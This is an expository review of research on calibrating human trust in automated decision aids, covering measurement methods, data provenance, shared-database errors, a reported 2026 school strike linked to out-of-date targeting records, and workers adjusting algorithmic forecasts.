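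H has to be on the same scale as M, which is also difficult. Ding and colleagues combined participants' decisions to accept or reject each answer, weighted at about 85 per cent, with ratings on a seven-point scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rating of 6 becomes 0.83, but a person who ticks 6 does not necessarily expect 83 per cent of the answers to be right. One step on the seven-point scale equals 0.17, more than twice the largest tolerance, although combining several answers reduces the effect.

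Timing also causes a problem, because the program revised M before the participant saw an answer and H only after she had rated it. A participant who spotted a flaw immediately could therefore still appear overtrusting for one step. Ding and colleagues tested the program on only 15 people. They concluded that a future version should compare the underlying evidence instead of two single numbers.

In *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, Henrique and Santos (2025) treat trust as observed reliance, so they don't need to estimate a feeling. They measure miscalibration as the reward a team would have earned by following the best opinion every time, minus the reward it did earn. If each image judged correctly is worth one point, an operator who follows the aid on all of 100 images loses 20 points, and one who follows it only on clear images loses 15. This ranking is sensible, but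 the measure penalizes even the better operator for errors that nobody could have foreseen. The calculation also requires the true outcomes, which an air-defence crew may never learn.

Some researchers doubt that calibration should be measured at all. *Trust in automated vehicles* argues that judging the balance between trust and capability gives more insight into why people use automation than measuring it objectively. Its example of good calibration is a driver who gets ready to take the wheel because she expects the car to hand back control. This is a reasonable way to study her thinking, but anyone who calls her trust well calibrated still needs to know whether the car was likely to hand back control. Asking users to judge their own calibration is riskier, because a user who trusts a bad system too much will usually believe that her trust is justified. *Cognitive transparency and trust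 calibration in explainable AI systems* relied on users' own judgements because the researchers had no data on the system's performance.

### What questionnaires, choices and heart rates miss

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, searched more than 1,000 papers for experiments on trust calibration and kept 96. They included only experiments in which researchers assessed trust, defined how capable the system was and compared the two. Showing only that an explanation increases trust was not enough, because users might then trust the system more than its capability justifies. Wischnewski and colleagues found that researchers' methods of measuring calibration often limited their conclusions. None of the experiments took place in the field.

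Questionnaires are the usual way to measure trust as an attitude. On a widely used scale that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000, people rate how much they agree with general statements about a system, such as that it is dependable. The Trust Of Automated Systems Test, or TOAST, measures separately how well people think they understand a system and how well they think it performs. Both scales score the system as a whole, so the operator with the aerial photographs could answer honestly without revealing that she trusts the aid equally on clear and cluttered images.

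Ratings of individual cases can reveal more than a general trust scale. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in the UK 15 predictions each from a system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Each person saw one of five sets of cases, and the system performed better on some sets than on others. Participants rated every prediction and also completed a general 30-item trust scale. The set they saw explained 6.4 per cent of the variation in the case ratings but only 0.2 per cent of the variation in the general scale, which suggests that the general scale is less sensitive to people's recent experience.

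The case ratings also had a weakness, because participants gave almost interchangeable answers when rating their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The correlations between the answers ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Researchers treat trust as a person's attitude and trustworthiness as a property of the system, but people without training may not make that distinction. Participants' calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases, but they never learned which predictions were right.

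Behavioural measures avoid the problem of wording. The simplest is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the user's final answer matches the aid's. But two parties who are often right will often agree even if neither relies on the other. Suppose the operator with the aerial photographs never looks at the aid's answers, and her errors are unrelated to the aid's. Both will be right on 60 per cent of the images and both wrong on 5 per cent, so their answers will match 65 per cent of the time.

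A switching rate removes these coincidences. The user answers first, then sees the aid's advice and gives a final answer. The researcher calculates how often the user changed her answer to match the aid's in the cases where they disagreed. On the same assumptions, the operator and the aid disagree on 35 images in every 100. Twenty of these are clear, and the aid is right on 15 of them. The other 15 are cluttered, and the aid is right on only five. Her best policy is to switch on all the clear images and none of the cluttered ones, which gives a switching rate of 57 per cent and an accuracy of 85 per cent. If she switched on a random 57 per cent of the disagreements, her accuracy would be only about 78 per cent. A switching rate is therefore informative only if the researcher also records the cases in which people switch.

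Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) measured both switching and stated trust in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*. Participants judged whether pictures contained more blue or more orange squares, with advice from an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 for the other. Among the 80 people whose data the researchers kept, stated trust did not change significantly in either group. Switching rose in one group and fell in the other. Neither trend was significant by itself, but the difference between them was. Final accuracy followed the aid's reliability much more clearly.

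Holland and colleagues conclude that people can change how much they depend on an aid without changing how much they trust it. The accuracy result is weak support for this, because people who switch to the aid's answer at a constant rate will do better whenever its advice improves. The switching result has another possible explanation. Advice from an aid that is always right differs from people's first answers only when those answers are wrong, and people were probably less sure of many of them. Advice from an aid that is right half the time also differs from many correct answers. People might therefore switch more often with the better aid without having changed their opinion of it.

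Behaviour also reflects goals other than accuracy. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* describes a way to account for this by multiplying a person's own chance of success by a number that represents how much she wants to do the task herself. If the operator with the aerial photographs is busy with a more urgent job, that number might be 0.75, which reduces the value of her own 75 per cent chance of success to about 56 per cent. It then makes sense for her to follow the aid even on cluttered images, where it is right 60 per cent of the time, although an observer who saw only her choices would call this overtrust.

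Researchers can record physiological signals, such as heart rate, without interrupting the user, which makes these signals attractive for flight tests. However, Ding and colleagues point out that heart rate reflects stress but not necessarily trust. An air-defence operator's heart rate may rise because she doubts the label "foe", or because she believes it and expects an attack.

### Trust in one component or in the whole system

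Many people now use several automated aids at once, and an error by one may affect their trust in the others. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, gives the example of a car whose adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, performs badly. The driver's trust is component-specific if they lose trust only in the cruise control, and system-wide, or lacking functional specificity, if they also lose trust in the car's other automated functions.

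Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, tested whether people trust automated aids separately or as a unit. In a simulated drone flight, 36 participants monitored two gauges while tracking a target. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants tended to treat the two aids as a unit, so errors by the unreliable aid reduced trust in the reliable one. The tracking task may have contributed to this result by leaving participants less attention for judging each aid separately.

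Experienced operators in a more realistic setting behaved differently. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, describes an experiment by Joseph Lyons and colleagues with 13 fighter pilots in an immersive cockpit simulator. Each pilot flew six missions with four drones, reported any unusual behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. In four missions, one drone made errors. The pilots' trust in the other drones did not fall significantly, although the unreliable drone increased their workload. To help the pilots tell the drones apart, the researchers had also given some of them different names and suggested that they had different capabilities, but this had no significant effect.

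With only 13 pilots, the experiment could have missed a modest loss of trust in the reliable drones, and Lyons called for replication with other groups and in other settings. Expertise could plausibly explain why the result differed from Keller and Rice's, but the tasks also differed. The pilots watched separate aircraft and had been told to look for errors in each, while Keller and Rice's participants had to divide their attention between the gauges and the target. Both results fit Muir and Moray's finding that distrust spread within a pump but not to independent components.

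Extending distrust from one component to another is sometimes reasonable. If two drones run the same navigation software and one flies to the wrong place, the other may be about to do the same. But if a damaged wing caused the error, the error is no reason to distrust the second drone. An operator therefore needs to know which parts the components share before deciding how far to extend her distrust.

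### Whether calibrated trust improves decisions

Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) asked in the title of a paper on trust and performance in an automation-aided task: *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* The aerial photograph example shows that they need not be. Suppose another operator believes that the aid is right on 80 per cent of clear images and 70 per cent of cluttered ones. Both estimates are wrong by ten points, but her own accuracy of 75 per cent falls between them, so she follows the aid only on clear images and is right 85 per cent of the time. Her colleague, who estimates the aid's overall accuracy correctly, is right 80 per cent of the time.

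A user deciding whether to follow an aid mainly needs to know whether it is better than she is on the case at hand. Some researchers define overtrust by this comparison. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a system that counted people as overtrusting when they wrongly believed the machine would do a task better than they would, and as undertrusting when they wrongly believed the opposite. The system gave them a cue only when they made one of these errors, which improved both trust and the team's performance.

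Attempts to correct people's estimates of an aid's accuracy have had mixed effects on how much they rely on it. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Jennifer Bauhs and Nancy Cooke in which information about a system helped users judge its reliability but barely affected their willingness to take its advice. By contrast, in a 2008 study of an aid for identifying combatants, people who knew the aid's reliability trusted and relied on it more than people who did not.

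An experiment published in 2020 by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy suggests why better calibration may not improve decisions. Displaying an AI model's confidence helped people calibrate their trust but was not enough to improve their joint decisions with the model. Improvement depended partly on whether people knew enough that the model did not. If the operator with the aerial photographs were right on only 55 per cent of cluttered images and the aid on 60 per cent, she should follow the aid even there, and learning its accuracy on them would not change her decision.

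*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) studied calibration of the model instead of the user. If a model's scores are calibrated, it rains on about 80 per cent of the days to which the model gives an 80 per cent chance of rain. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people decided whether to approve loans. Each group saw a different version of the model's scores. Calibration reduced the scores' average error from about nine percentage points for rain and six for loans to less than one for both. Neither people's stated trust nor the link between the scores and their decisions changed noticeably.

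The researchers then adjusted the scores for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a theory of choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low probabilities as higher. Nizri and colleagues used the formula

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

where p is the stated probability, w(p) is how likely it seems to the reader, and γ is 0.71, a value estimated from a survey of Americans. A stated 90 per cent then feels like about 79 per cent, and a stated 10 per cent like about 17. The researchers approximately reversed this distortion, so that a true chance of about 80 per cent appeared on the screen as about 90. People's decisions then followed the scores more closely than they followed ordinary calibrated scores, although their stated trust still did not change.

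This shows that behaviour can change without a change in trust questionnaire scores. The researchers measured how closely people followed the model, not how often they were right, so the result does not show that decisions improved. The adjusted scores were also no longer accurate as stated. Kailas Vodrahalli, Tobias Gerstenberg and James Zou had reported in 2022 that presenting an AI as more confident than it should be can make people more accurate when they use its advice. That fits Logg and colleagues' finding that people give advice too little weight, but exaggerated confidence will also make wrong answers more persuasive.

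In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles to solve, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI. The AI was right on half of the puzzles and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. Seeing the advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels were calibrated, but by only 2 points when they were miscalibrated.

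"Calibrated" meant different things in the two experiments. Fregosi and colleagues called advice calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, so people could practically tell from the confidence when to follow it. Under Nizri and colleagues' definition, a forecaster who gives a 50 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated if it rains on half the days, even though the forecast is useless for choosing a day for a picnic. The puzzle experiment therefore shows the value of a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones, which is closer to resolution. It also shows the danger of a misleading signal, since people tended to accept wrong answers when the AI expressed high confidence.

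A more basic objection is that calibration is often the wrong goal. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes a hypothetical hiker who reaches a fork in a trail as a storm approaches. An AI correctly tells her that the left path is shorter. She takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and injures her head. Her trust in the advice was justified, but nobody had asked whether she needed the shortest path, or whether she should have waited or turned back.

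Benk and Sokol argue that calibration makes sense for "small-world" problems, in which the options and possible outcomes are known. Calibration requires a correct answer against which to judge the AI, stable goals and a fixed set of choices. "Large-world" problems may lack these, and the AI may even change what the user wants. They also point out that relying on advice is only one way to deal with uncertainty. People can, for instance, follow a rule or proceed in small steps.

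The objection limits where the gap formula applies but does not refute it. An aerial photograph either contains a vehicle or does not, so trust in a vehicle-detection aid can be too high or too low. Benk and Sokol accept this and say they are criticizing calibration only as a general-purpose standard. They would judge a decision by whether the process suited the person's goals, but they acknowledge that most people would find it absurd to call the injured hiker's choice a success.

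Their point about rules also supports a common reply to findings of poorly calibrated trust, which is that people can rely on an aid appropriately even when the trust they report doesn't match its reliability. A supervisor could instruct operators to follow the aid on clear images and use their own judgement on cluttered ones. Everyone who obeyed would be right 85 per cent of the time, whatever they wrote on a questionnaire. That may be enough for an organisation that cares only about results in stable conditions.

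The rule stops working if the aid changes. Suppose a software update reduces the aid's accuracy on clear images from 90 to 70 per cent. Operators who keep following the rule will now be right about 72 per cent of the time, which is worse than without the aid. An operator whose trust follows the aid's performance has a reason to question the rule if she learns which of the aid's answers were wrong.

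## How the source and age of the data affect trust

An aid can become less accurate without any change to its software, because its records get older. The flight plans in the aircraft aid's file may be right at dawn but wrong by noon, after airlines have delayed or rerouted flights. The program still uses them the same way, so an operator who learned in the early morning how often the aid is right will trust it too much at noon. She could correct for this if she knew the data's provenance, which is its recorded origin, age and handling.

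### Three faults behind the same wrong label

Suppose the aid labels an airliner "foe". The data may have been bad, for example if the aid compared the airliner's route with yesterday's flight plans. The processing may have been bad, if every input was right but the program classified a normal descent as an attack. Or someone may have tampered with the data by altering the flight plan file or sending the radar false signals. The operator sees "foe" in all three cases, but the cause determines which other labels she should doubt.

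| Cause | Labels to doubt | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Those that depend on the same out-of-date file | Update the file |
| Bad processing | Those for aircraft in similar situations, even with fresh data | Correct the program |
| Tampering | Any that the attacker could have affected, especially where an error would help the attacker | Shut the attacker out, then recheck the data |

An operator who misjudges why an automated aid made an error may distrust the wrong part of the system. She may stop using a good classifier because she blames it for errors caused by an old data file. If the classifier is at fault but she blames the file, she will start trusting the aid again once the file is updated, even though the fault remains.

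Tampering also weakens the evidence on which people usually base their trust. Malfunctions happen whether or not they do much harm, but an attacker can leave the aid alone for months and interfere on the day of a raid, so a long record of correct labels is weak evidence about that day. Attacks are also hard to recognise because missing reports, floods of reports and sources that contradict each other are common in ordinary operations. An operator may therefore mistake the first signs of an attack for routine problems.

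Ann Bisantz and Younho Seong investigated whether people react to the cause of a failure as well as to the failure itself. In *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids* (2000; expanded into a journal article in 2001), they varied whether they attributed an aid's failures to malfunction or to sabotage. The results gave some support to their account of what influences trust. In a US Air Force thesis, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (2002), Daly took this research to indicate that attacks on information make it seem less reliable, so that people trust the automation less and find other ways to do the task.

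That is a weaker claim than saying that sabotage reduces trust in an aid more than the same number of malfunctions does. People could justifiably distrust a sabotaged aid more, since sabotage may strike when an error would do the most harm. But they might also forgive a sabotaged aid more readily than a badly built one.

Busy operators may rely on an automated system even when they distrust its data. In a simulated command task, Daly varied people's trust in the automation and their workload. People who trusted the automation more used it more, but the results suggested that a heavy workload weakened this link. Daly also describes a 1996 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people used an aid more as unreliable information became harder to verify, regardless of how unreliable it was.

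### When each source carries a reliability rating

One remedy is to show a rating beside each source, such as "90 per cent accurate". In experiments published in 2016, a team led by the US Army Research Laboratory tested such ratings in a game where players sent units across a map of 196 squares to capture hidden targets. In one experiment, 28 pairs of students played. One partner read the intelligence reports and marked likely positions, and the other directed the units.

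The reports came from two sources. One gave the right square 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, and wrong reports were always off by one square. Each pair played one round with correct source ratings, one with no ratings and one with the two ratings swapped. Pairs took an average of 11.2 seconds to capture a target with correct ratings, 13.2 with none and 17.0 with swapped ones.

Swapped ratings slowed the players significantly compared with correct ratings or no ratings. The difference between correct ratings and no ratings was not significant, although an experiment with 28 pairs could have missed a real gain of two seconds. Players without ratings may also have worked out which source was better, because they learned where each target was when they captured it. The experiment is therefore better evidence that false provenance does harm than that true provenance helps. The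 harm from false ratings matters for tampering because an attacker who can alter a record may also be able to alter its rating.

More data did not help these players either. In the other experiment, 24 civilian employees of the laboratory played alone and received one, five or nine reports about each target. Each report was right half the time. The players took about 19 seconds per target with one report and 21 with five or nine, but the difference was not significant. A program that combined the reports perfectly became much faster with more reports, so the extra reports contained useful information that people could not extract in time.

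Partners who could both see all the information trusted each other less than partners who saw only what their own jobs required (3.42 against 3.76 on a four-point scale). The researchers suggest that players who could see their partner's evidence began to second-guess the partner's decisions. The two groups did not differ significantly in speed.

### Two aids that share a database

Operators often check one aid against another, but this works poorly if both use the same data. Suppose an aid gives yes-or-no answers about whether buildings are in military use. Records are out of date for 10 per cent of the buildings, and the aid is always wrong about these. It is right about 95 per cent of the rest, so it is right about 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5 per cent of buildings overall. A second aid is equally accurate and uses the same database, but its errors on current records are unrelated to the first aid's.

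| | Both right | Both wrong | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | 81.2% | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| What a user expects if she assumes all errors are independent | 73.1% | 2.1% | 24.8% |

Each aid is wrong on 14.5 per cent of buildings. Both are wrong on every out-of-date record, and on another 0.2 per cent of buildings by coincidence, so when the aids agree, they are wrong about 11 per cent of the time (10.2 out of 91.4). A user who assumes the errors are independent expects both aids to be wrong on 2.1 per cent of buildings (0.145 × 0.145), and expects them to be wrong about 3 per cent of the time when they agree (2.1 out of 75.2). Agreement from a second aid removes less than a quarter of the risk of relying on one.

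A third aid with the same database would slightly raise the error rate of unanimous answers, to 11.5 per cent, because three aids agree less often than two about current records but still always agree about old ones. The user would expect an error rate of only 0.5 per cent.

Disagreement between these aids is a reassuring sign that a record is current, because they never disagree about old ones. A user who expects them to disagree on a quarter of buildings, but finds that they disagree on fewer than a tenth, also has reason to suspect that their agreement has a common cause, even if she knows nothing about the database. Real databases are less extreme, since many old records are still correct. But the same problem arises when several people review a target one after another and all consult the same old record.

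### Whether trust in five things multiplies

Data is only one of the things a user has to trust. Balis and O'Neill (2022) proposed five "trust points" for military AI in *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Deployment trust concerns what people use the AI for, data trust concerns its inputs, process trust concerns how it handles them, and output trust concerns what it produces. The fifth is trust in the organisation around the system, including its headquarters, its commanders and the checks they apply.

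Balis and O'Neill consider data harder to test than hardware or software. Armed forces control some of their data, but they also use open-source material that nobody has checked, and an adversary may insert false data or overload the system with irrelevant data. Trust in a process can come from trust in people. When the French army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachutists lost confidence. They regained it when the machine's supervisor was required to jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed.

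They also claim that the five points are "multiplicative", so that if trust in one is zero, the whole is zero. Written out, the claim is

T = deployment × data × process × output × organisation

where each factor is a level of trust. They drew their framework from earlier literature and interviews, and did not measure whether people's trust combines in this way.

The claim is plausible when the user can't check the result. If the aircraft aid's data has no connection with the aircraft in the sky, even a perfect program will produce worthless labels. But this doesn't show that trust multiplies, because overall trust would also be zero if it equaled the lowest of the five scores. The two rules differ when no score is zero. If an operator scores each point at 0.9, overall trust is 0.9 under the lowest-score rule and 0.59 under multiplication. Researchers could ask operators to rate the five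 points and the whole system, then see which rule fits better.

Multiplication can also count the same doubt twice. An operator who doubts the data will usually doubt the output as a result. If she scores both at 0.5 and everything else at 1, the formula gives 0.25, even though she has only one reason for doubt.

A user who can check outputs independently may not need to trust the data at all. Suppose an aid reports, based on an anonymous tip, that a vehicle is parked behind a barn. An operator who doesn't trust the tip can still send a drone to look and rely on what it finds as evidence. Balis and O'Neill observe that outputs are easiest to verify when they describe things that people can know and check, such as the state of their own forces. An enemy's intentions are much harder to verify.

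A defender of the claim could answer that this operator is not trusting the aid, because the check removes the vulnerability that trust requires. That answer supports a claim about trust, but not the claim that people should not use a system whose data they distrust. The check also has to be independent, which a second aid using the same database would not be, and she needs time to do it. Even then, she can check only what the aid reports. If it doesn't report a vehicle behind another barn, she has no reason to send the drone there, so she still has to trust that nothing is there when the aid reports nothing.

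Untrustworthy data can still be useful if its errors are predictable. In the target-hunting game, the worse source named the wrong square nine times out of ten, but a player who knew that its errors were always one square off could narrow the search from 196 squares to about five. Ignoring the source out of distrust would have wasted that information.

Not all the other factors behave like the data. If commanders or the public reject AI for a purpose, nobody will use it for that purpose however good its data is, so zero deployment trust works as a veto. But an operator with zero trust in the organisation may still use the aid if her superiors order her to. Balis and O'Neill also advise armed forces to strengthen other kinds of trust as AI becomes harder to explain. If the kinds of trust multiply, this can compensate for low process trust, but not for zero process trust. Their claim works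 better as a list of factors that could each prevent a system's adoption than as a formula for how much an operator trusts it.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) put the deaths at 156 civilians, including 120 children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, and Iranian state media reported 182.

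In March, the New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the US responsible for the incident. In September, the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility, although Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November, when O'Connor's account appeared. Most public information about the causes comes from officials and other sources who spoke to reporters, often anonymously.

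According to these accounts, the target data was years out of date. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019. The US had classified it as a naval facility, but it had become a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database, so commanders never saw the note. Others reviewed the building several times but did not update the database. The database's core dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

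Public evidence could have corrected the record. According to Just Security, the school had been online for years, and open satellite imagery showed its civilian use by February 2026. Officers at Central Command reportedly drew up the coordinates from the old data without checking it against current sources. A letter from the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) nevertheless refers to the school's inclusion on "lists of verified targets". The repeated reviews may have missed the error because they relied on the same data, just as two aids that share a database can repeat the same mistake.

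Another allegation is that senior commanders bypassed warnings in the databases that intelligence about possible targets was severely out of date. It comes from sources cited by Cohen in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July 2026. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. In a letter that month demanding the inquiry's report (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), 25 senators treated these accounts as allegations and asked whether the department had enough targeting staff, training and technical safeguards.

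*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter, summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in the inquiry named flawed intelligence, old imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing causes. The newsletter's headline is therefore stronger than its summary supports. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

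### What part the AI played

The software is the Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps staff plan strikes. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before Maven.

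*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, March 2026) gave an opposing account. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain target lists. They said the compound was probably on a list the US had compiled over decades, and that human reviewers would normally have rechecked it in the last day or two before the strike. Albergotti argued that an AI system would have been unlikely to make this error, since an internet search could have found the school. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be the cause.

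Later reports are less favourable to the software. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault.

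These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest because they address different questions. None of them attributes the false record, which existed by 2019, to an AI system. Maven could still have recommended the site based on that record, and staff could have checked less because the software had already done so much of the work. In that case, the program may have processed its inputs as intended, and Palantir could be right that it did not malfunction. A person who gives final approval based on the same old record adds no new information about the target.

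Speed makes this kind of error more dangerous. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many people worked at once and planners had prepared fixed targets in advance. If the software lets the same staff prepare ten times as many strikes, they have a tenth of the time to check each record unless checking also gets faster.

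Overtrust is only one explanation for what the commanders did. If they never saw the warnings, they may have trusted the data too much. If they saw them and went ahead for "expediency", as CNN's sources allege, they may have doubted the data but accepted the risk. Better information about the data's age would help in the first case, but not necessarily in the second.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military has also added more open-source information and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets. Maven still can't correct old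 entries in the official databases, so an error can return when someone next uses the record.

The military may also have missed a chance to learn from the strike. Cohen's sources said that by early July, commanders had not ordered the standard third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace it. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks the answer afterwards. Without such checks, staff have no record from which to learn how far to trust the data.

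### Whether showing provenance helps

In principle, a reliable date on each record can help a great deal. In the example of the two aids with one database, a user who knew which records were out of date could set those buildings aside to be checked again. When the aids agreed about the remaining buildings, they would be wrong only 0.3 per cent of the time, down from 11 per cent. The user benefits only if she reads the date, believes it and has time to act on it.

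Recent experiments with chatbots suggest that people often trust answers with citations without checking the sources. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Yifan Ding, Matthew Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers more when there were citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although they may have checked because they were already doubtful.

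In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong, but people relied less on its wrong answers when it also provided sources. This is compatible with the earlier result, because that experiment measured how much people trusted an answer, while this one measured whether they used it when it was wrong. Sources can raise trust in general and still help people reject particular errors, if the sources are relevant and people can consult them.

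Neither experiment involved a commander with hundreds of targets to approve. A record's date may also be a weak signal for such a commander, because most buildings keep the same use for years. Most warnings about old records would therefore be false alarms, and reviewers might learn to dismiss them. A warning that combined the record's age with signs of change, such as a new wall and a separate entrance in recent images, would be harder to dismiss.

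Organisations can also require checks on old data rather than leave the choice to a hurried user. A targeting system could block any record older than a set limit until someone had compared it with a current image. This rule would slow the first day of a campaign, and commanders under pressure might demand a way round it. But it would apply however much users trusted the data, and the log would record who overrode it and when.

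## What changes when people supply the inputs or adjust the result

In many jobs, the user of a system supplies some of its data or changes its answer before anyone acts on it. Suppose a company sells drinks from vending machines and uses a program to forecast how many cans of iced tea each machine will sell next month. The worker who fills the machines can contribute in four ways, and she learns something from each about the result that a bystander would not know.

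| Contribution | Example | What she knows that a bystander does not |
|---|---|---|
| Entering facts | She reports how many cans were left in the machine | Whether she counted the cans or guessed |
| Giving a forecast that the system blends in | She predicts sales of 100 cans, and the program combines this with its own figure | That part of the result is her own opinion |
| Setting goals or limits | She tells the program never to let the machine run out of water | What the program was trying to achieve, and which options it could not consider |
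| Editing the output | She changes the program's forecast from 140 to 125 | What the program originally recommended, and why she changed it |

A user learns about only one part of the result from each contribution she makes. If she entered the stock count, she knows how good the count is but not what the program does with it. If she gave a forecast, she can't tell how much it affected the result unless the company tells her what weight it received.

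Limits on a system's output can make a result look better or worse than it is. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) describes the rules for clearance sales at the fashion retailer Zara. Once a sale begins, prices can't go up, and products of the same kind that had the same price during the season must still be priced the same as each other. A manager who knows these rules understands that the software recommends the best price the rules allow, which may not be the best price for a particular shirt.

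Edits can mislead people who see only the final results about how accurate a system is. Suppose a program gets 80 of 100 forecasts right, and a worker corrects ten of the 20 wrong forecasts without changing any correct ones. Her manager sees 90 correct forecasts and may credit them all to the program. If he then moves her to other work, accuracy will drop to 80 per cent.

People who contribute to a result may seem to have good reason to trust it more than a bystander would. They may have information the system lacks, understand what they helped to make, and be able to correct the result when it is wrong.

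### Whether people add information the system lacks

Workers often know things that are missing from a system's data, but they also depart from its advice for other reasons. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, studied warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where packers follow an algorithm's instructions on which box to use and in what order to pack the items. Packers departed from these instructions for 5.8 per cent of packages, and doing so increased packing time.

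Sun and colleagues distinguish two kinds of deviation. In an information deviation, the packer has information the algorithm lacks and has a better solution. In a complexity deviation, the packer can't or won't follow the instructions exactly. WashU Olin's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) gives the example of an order that is hard to pack because it contains many items. A packer who takes a bigger box for such an order may only have found an easier way to pack it, not necessarily a better one.

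The researchers then built an algorithm that predicted when packers were likely to switch to a larger box and changed those instructions in advance. In a field experiment, they randomly assigned orders to the new algorithm or the original one. For the targeted packages, packers switched to a larger box 23.8 per cent of the time with the new algorithm and 29.5 per cent with the original, and average packing time was 4.5 per cent lower. WashU Olin reported that the change could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year. Packers followed the new instructions more often because the instructions were closer to what they would have done anyway, so their trust in the algorithm may not have changed.

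Even people who do have extra information may not use it well. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, propose that people tend to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and to use the same weights every time. If H is the person's prediction and A is the algorithm's, the final prediction is

F = wA + (1 − w)H

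where w, the weight on the algorithm, stays the same whether or not the person knows something useful. The researchers call this naive advice weighting.

Suppose the vending-machine worker always gives the two forecasts equal weight. In an ordinary month, she has no information that the program lacks, and the program forecasts better than she does, so she should accept its figure. In another month, she knows that a festival beside the machine will raise sales 60 above the program's forecast.

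| | Her forecast | Program's forecast | Average of the two | Best forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 100 | 140 | 120 | 140 |
| Month with a festival | 180 | 140 | 160 | 200 |

She ends up 20 cans too low in the ordinary month because she follows the program too little, and 40 too low in the festival month because she follows it too much. A manager who looked only at the average weight she gave the program could not find the problem, because no single weight is right for both months.

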